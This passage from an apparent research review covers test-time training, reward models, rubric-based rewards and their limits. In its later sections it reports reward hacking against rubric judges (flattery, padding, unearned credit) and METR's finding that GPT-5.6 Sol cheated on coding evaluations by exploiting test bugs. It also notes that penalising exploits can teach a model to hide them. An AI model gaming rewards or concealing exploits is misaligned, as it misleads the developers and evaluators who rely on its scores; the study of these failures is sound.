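| Second inequality, higher | TTT-Discover, 120 billion | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| Second inequality, higher | ThetaEvolve, 8 billion | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
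| Third inequality, lower | ThetaEvolve, 8 billion | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| Determinant, higher | ThetaEvolve, 8 billion | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

Notes gave the best score in all nine comparisons. In two of them (the third and fifth rows), weight updates did no better than plain search with frozen weights. On two tasks, combining notes and weight updates gave worse scores than either method alone.

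Notes also took much less computation. In the three tasks Liu and colleagues measured, all with the 8-billion-weight model, TTME used 83–85% fewer operations than weight updates and finished in about half the time, excluding the time spent scoring solutions. Most of the saving in operations is unsurprising, because leaving out training should save about 75% if training takes three times as much computation as writing.

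The study is less conclusive than its consistent results suggest. Liu and colleagues ran the versions with frozen weights themselves but took the scores for weight updates from the original papers, so the two sets of runs may differ in ways unrelated to notes or training. They ran the ThetaEvolve tasks with only one random seed and don't report how much scores vary from run to run.

That variation could be large compared with the differences in the table. On the minimum overlap problem, separate attempts by gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380906 in earlier experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Liu and colleagues ran the same frozen model for the same number of attempts, but let it build on earlier solutions, and got a worse result of 0.380945. Either reuse hurt on this problem, or chance and small differences in setup can shift the result by about 0.00004, which is more than the 0.000014 advantage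 of notes over weight updates.

All five tasks are also mathematical constructions, which a program can score exactly. None is like the kernel competition, where weight updates helped most.

In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about learning from notes. In their system, one model writes the prompts, tools and control software that a second, frozen model uses to search for solutions. They compared letting the first model learn only from what it read in its prompt with also training its weights. Training the weights gave better results on 11 of 13 tasks, tied on one and did slightly worse on the other, though each result comes from a single run.

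In a smaller experiment on two mathematical tasks, Ma and colleagues compared adapting through the prompt, training the model that directs the search, and training the model that writes the solutions, as TTT-Discover does. After 128 attempts, training the search model was well ahead and training the solution writer was furthest behind. The experiment stopped at 320 attempts, far fewer than TTT-Discover's 25,600, so it mainly shows which method learns fastest from few attempts. The results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' view that updating the solution writer isn't the best use of compute, but not with their view that notes make all weight updates unnecessary.

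Ma and colleagues also list results from other systems. SimpleTES, a fixed-weight search, reached 0.380868 on the minimum overlap problem with gpt-oss-120b, slightly better than TTT-Discover with the same model. On the determinant task, SimpleTES scored 0.936. The 0.576 from weight updates and the 0.580 from notes are both poor by comparison, so the gap between them is little evidence of which method would find an excellent solution.

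### Training a small adviser

Updating the model that writes the solutions takes a lot of compute, because writing good code requires a large model. The score is also an ambiguous training signal, since a good idea with a bug in the code earns the same low score as a bad idea. Jiang and colleagues separated proposing ideas from writing code in a system called Guidance-TTT. A small adviser model reads a summary of an existing solution and its score, then proposes a change in ordinary language. A large frozen model writes the new program. The software scores the program and uses the result to update only the adviser.

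They tested versions of this on packing irregular shapes and on the kernel task from TTT-Discover. The adviser had 8 billion weights, and a frozen GLM-5.2 wrote the programs.

| Version | Packing score (higher is better) | Kernel time in microseconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adviser with frozen writer | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Frozen adviser with frozen writer | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| 8-billion-weight model trained to write the programs itself | 41.63 | 9,665 |
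| Trained adviser that also sees a second solution | 82.12 | 1,167 |

Training the adviser raised the packing score by 7 points, beating the best human score of 89.10, but it cut the kernel's runtime by only 2.5%. Most of the advantage over the third version comes from having a large model write the code. The adviser's input can also matter as much as its training. In the last version, showing the adviser a summary of a second solution sped up the kernel by more than training had, but lowered the packing score by almost 10 points.

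Guidance-TTT also costs less than TTT-Discover. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the programs for both, a Guidance-TTT run with a trained adviser cost about $120 and scored 83.19 on packing, while TTT-Discover cost about $283 and scored 83.72. Jiang and colleagues describe this as accepting a slightly lower score for a lower price. Much of the saving comes from Guidance-TTT making 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600.

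### Problems without partial credit

Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that TTT-Discover currently works only on problems with continuous rewards. On a pass-or-fail problem, every failed attempt gets the same reward, so training can't reinforce the better attempts until one succeeds, and by then the problem is solved. The cube problem and the open Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra attempted in Lean are all pass-or-fail.

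AlphaProof gets around this by practising on variants, but it needs a proof checker to score them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important direction for future work is problems with pass-or-fail rewards, problems with rare rewards, and fields where no program can check the answer.

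## Can rewards be built for tasks that no program can check?

Developers already use reinforcement learning on medical advice, research plans and ordinary conversation, although no program can check the results. They use a judge instead, which can be a network trained on human choices, a language model with a checklist, or a vote among the model's own answers. Any of these will produce a score for training. It is harder to make sure that a higher score still means a better answer after hundreds of weight updates have pushed the model towards whatever scores well.

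### Models of human preference

In the established method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. After this one round of human work, the reward model can score millions of answers. Yin and colleagues used such a reward to make a small model much better at conversation, though a language model judged the results.

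A reward model trained on people's choices between answers learns whatever predicts those choices, including things that have little to do with quality. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people choosing as examples.

To measure the damage directly, researchers would have to keep asking people to judge new answers throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and tracked the true score with the gold model.

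The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. When the software simply picks the highest-scoring of n attempts, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the improvement over the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the starting model's. For the best of n attempts, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

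| Attempts to pick from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these constants, picking from 22,000 attempts is hardly better than picking from six, and picking from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 attempts, then found that it still held at 60,000.

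Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

Purely random errors wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score one point higher are then half a point better on average, so selecting for higher scores would still improve quality. The fall therefore requires a different kind of error, such as a type of bad answer that the reward model consistently overrates and that optimisation makes more common.

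These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the "true" score was itself a model's output. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for response length didn't eliminate it.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

A rubric replaces the single overall impression with a list of criteria written for one particular prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a reference answer to work from. A second language model judged which criteria an answer met. In the simplest version, the reward is

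$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are phrased so that avoiding the mistake earns the points.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A short invented rubric might look like this.

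| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Tells her to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions rest and ice | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Met | Met |

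The weights add up to 4.6. The short answer scores 3.6/4.6, or 0.78, and the longer one scores 1.0. But suppose the longer answer also tells her to take 2 grams of paracetamol every four hours, which is 12 grams a day, three times the usual adult maximum. No criterion covers the dose, so the reward is still 1.0, and training makes the dangerous answer more likely. A criterion about the dose could be added, but it is impossible to list every possible mistake in advance.

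Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and having it give one score from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
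| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with rubrics clearly beat training on overall scores given without them here, and criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria. But in the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and scored the trained models on HealthBench, so the same grading errors could have inflated both. The gain on GPQA is more reliable evidence because its multiple-choice questions have known answers. On that test, models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on overall scores without rubrics.

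### What rubric training gets wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, found that GPT-4o-mini was a weak judge. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and a panel of three more capable models from different companies checked the results. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured how many of them all three panel models rejected.

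| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was undeserved. The run's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. Both judges passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims the answers never made, and accepted related ideas in place of the right one. In the warfarin example, a judge might accept "watch out for bleeding" as a list of warning signs.

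Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

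The rubrics are a likely explanation, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving out something bad. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench similarly puts 76% of its weight on including things, so higher scores on it, including the earlier gains, don't prove that the advice improved.

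The panel consists of models, which may share blind spots with the training judges. It agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check didn't cover its overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup only once.

### Research plans judged by researchers

Evidence from human judges is more favourable to rubric training in another field. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. One model extracted a research goal and candidate criteria from each published paper, and another narrowed the criteria to ten. A frozen copy of the model being trained graded the plans. Grading was easier than planning because the grader had the criteria and the model writing the plan did not.

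The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, which took 225 hours in total.

| Question | Experts who chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough and sound | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
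| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

The overall gain was modest, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, but it is unlikely to be just an artefact of the grader. The two low figures match a weakness in the grader, which rated the plans as increasingly efficient when a stronger model rated them as less efficient.

The training design may explain why the experts preferred these plans, while Mahmoud and colleagues' panel disliked the medical answers. Goel and colleagues capped the plans at 750 words because early runs had produced much longer ones. The grader had to look for faults, such as vague proposals and overlooked flaws, before giving credit for a criterion. They used the version from step 100 because, after about 120 steps, the grader's scores kept rising while those of the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge. The two studies also differed in their subjects and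 judges, which could matter just as much.

### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model outputs its score in one pass. A generative reward model first writes an assessment, so a developer can use inference compute for judging as well as for answering. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version. For each prompt, the model writes its own principles for a good answer, uses them to criticise the answers and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it to give the highest score to the answer already labelled as best.

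The principles and criticisms vary between runs, so the scores from several runs can be added together. On a group of benchmarks that test whether a judge can identify the better answer, a single run averaged 67.9% and 32 combined runs reached 71.0%. Using a second model to discard the weaker assessments raised this to 72.8%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o.

Even with 32 times the compute and a filter, the judge was wrong more than a quarter of the time. Long reasoning wasn't an easy fix either, since DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a less specialised DeepSeek judge on a sample of 300 comparisons. On questions with objectively correct answers, the best version of the judge scored 63.2%, compared with 66.7% for a conventional reward model of the same size.

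These benchmarks measure how well the judge ranks existing answers, but not whether it would remain reliable as a reward, when training keeps producing answers that exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek's later verifier for mathematical proofs did work as a training reward, but mathematics has much clearer standards of correctness than most writing.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses no outside judge. The model answers each question 64 times, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and attempts that match it earn a reward of 1. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the official answers, then tested them on the same questions.

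| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The trained models also beat the original models' majority vote, although that vote had supplied the first rewards. As the model improves, its votes improve.

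On AIME, the vote picked the right answer only 37% of the time at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were widely scattered, so even when the vote was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly earned zero.

Training can push the model towards a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are right. Suppose that 10 of 64 attempts share one wrong answer, 5 give the correct answer, and the other 49 give scattered wrong answers. If the vote rewards only the most common answer, the 49 scattered attempts correctly get zero, so 77% of the rewards are right. But GRPO gives the 10 popular wrong attempts an advantage of +2.3 and every other attempt, including the 5 correct ones, −0.4. Any overall gain must come from problems where the vote is right, or from general habits such as finishing within the token limit.

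Those habits may explain much of the improvement. A smaller Qwen model initially solved only 26% of the easiest MATH problems but 36% of the medium ones, which suggests that it was failing for reasons other than the mathematics. After training, its answers to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long and 71% were correct. Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, so the Llama gains are better evidence that the votes themselves help.

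Several later papers address popular wrong answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a wrong answer's share of the vote can grow from round to round, and uses tools to check answers before they influence the vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks each problem's votes and intervenes when the correct answer may disappear. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of attempts to one winning answer throws away useful information about the rest.

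Another possible signal is the model's confidence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) measures it as the negative average log probability of the k most likely next tokens. With k = 2, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 2.3, so a higher value means more certainty. But models can be highly confident in wrong answers, and choosing the most confident attempt lowered accuracy in the experiment by Hariri and colleagues.

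Neither method helps much with essays or advice, where answers rarely match and confidence doesn't indicate whether an argument is good. Self-generated rewards mainly help with questions that have a definite answer nobody has written down.

### Outcomes in the world

The most direct reward for a research plan would be the result of carrying it out. Goel and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but consider it impractical for most science. Medicine has no sufficiently realistic simulator, and a model early in training would propose many flawed plans, which would waste resources and could harm patients. The researchers used the experts' predictions instead, so nobody knows whether the preferred plans would have produced better research.

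Outcomes that are too slow or expensive to use as training rewards could still be used to test a judge. A laboratory that carried out both plans in each of 50 pairs would learn how often its judge had picked the better one. This would be far cheaper than carrying out the tens of thousands of plans in a training run, but it would show only how the judge performs on plans written so far.

### Checkable tasks have faulty rewards too

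When a program checks a solution, the result depends on tests that people wrote. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, which expert engineers had already screened for bad tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports auditing 138 of these problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

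Of the audited problems, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and rejected working fixes because of details the description didn't require. One test required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the description. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests that were too wide and checked for unrequested features. In one case, the tests covered three separate faults, but only one was in the description.

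The 59.4% applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI chose because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed these 82 and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models could pass unfair tests because they had seen the answers. In one case, GPT-5.2's chain of thought included a required setting memorized from the software's release notes. Rewarding a model for passing such a test would train it to guess or recall what the test requires, while a correct fix written from the description would get no reward.

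Tests can also reward attempts that don't do the task. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended.

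| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The results come from an evaluation, so they don't show how the model learned to cheat. But if a developer used these tasks for training, any exploit that the software failed to detect would earn the full reward.

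Rubrics can improve some of these rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics to penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also cites a study in which combining checked answers with rubric scores worked better than using either alone.

### Limiting reward hacking

Models tend to hack rewards on program-checked tasks by exploiting explicit rules. For tasks graded with rubrics, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding. The paper introduces a test environment in which researchers give the judge a known bias to see how the model exploits it during training and whether a detector catches this.

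The best-measured countermeasure is using a stronger judge. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this reduced the loss in overall quality, rated without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science.

Stopping early also helps, but the developer has to know when to stop. The weak judge's scores couldn't be used to decide this, because they were still rising at or near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In training with the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. However, the method can't detect a bad rubric, because it only measures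 how well the model has learned the rubric.

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point during training, which slows useful learning as well as harmful learning. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, removing the penalty raised the share of criteria satisfied, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, from 23.3% to 29.7%.

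Other methods make the reward harder to predict or more conservative. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so a standard template can't reliably satisfy the rubric. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models, or lowering the reward where it is uncertain, can reduce overoptimisation.

Penalising every exploit that a monitor detects can teach a model to hide its exploits. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, because this policy reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR also warns that a future model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection.

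### How far the restriction moves

These results show that reinforcement learning can work even where no program can check the answer. Experts preferred research plans from a model trained using grades from a frozen copy of itself, and preference models make it possible to train models for conversation. But all these methods need a judge that can tell better answers from worse ones, and much of the judge's ability comes from work people have already done. DeepSeek's judge learned from labelled comparisons, and the criteria for grading research plans came from finished papers.

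The HealthBench results roughly show how much this borrowed knowledge matters. A rubric based on a reference answer raised the score by 12 points over unaided judging, and a rubric written without one raised it by about 8. About two thirds of the benefit therefore remained without the reference answer, although the test also used rubrics. An unanswered research question has no finished paper to take criteria from, and a model's own list may leave out what makes the problem hard.

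The judge's quality also limits how much training compute is useful, because once the reward diverges from true quality, more training makes the answers worse. Finding that point requires a better judge than the one in use. Goel and colleagues had one because they were training a fairly small model, but they note that a frontier developer would need human experts. Their single comparison took 225 hours, so repeating it at 20 points during training would take 4,500 hours for one kind of task.

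Judges improve as models improve. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. Whether this is enough depends on whether more capable models also get better at exploiting their judges. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model didn't overoptimise more against the same reward model, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw almost the same rise in undeserved credit for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. But GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of detected cheating suggests that results from small models may not hold for the most capable ones.
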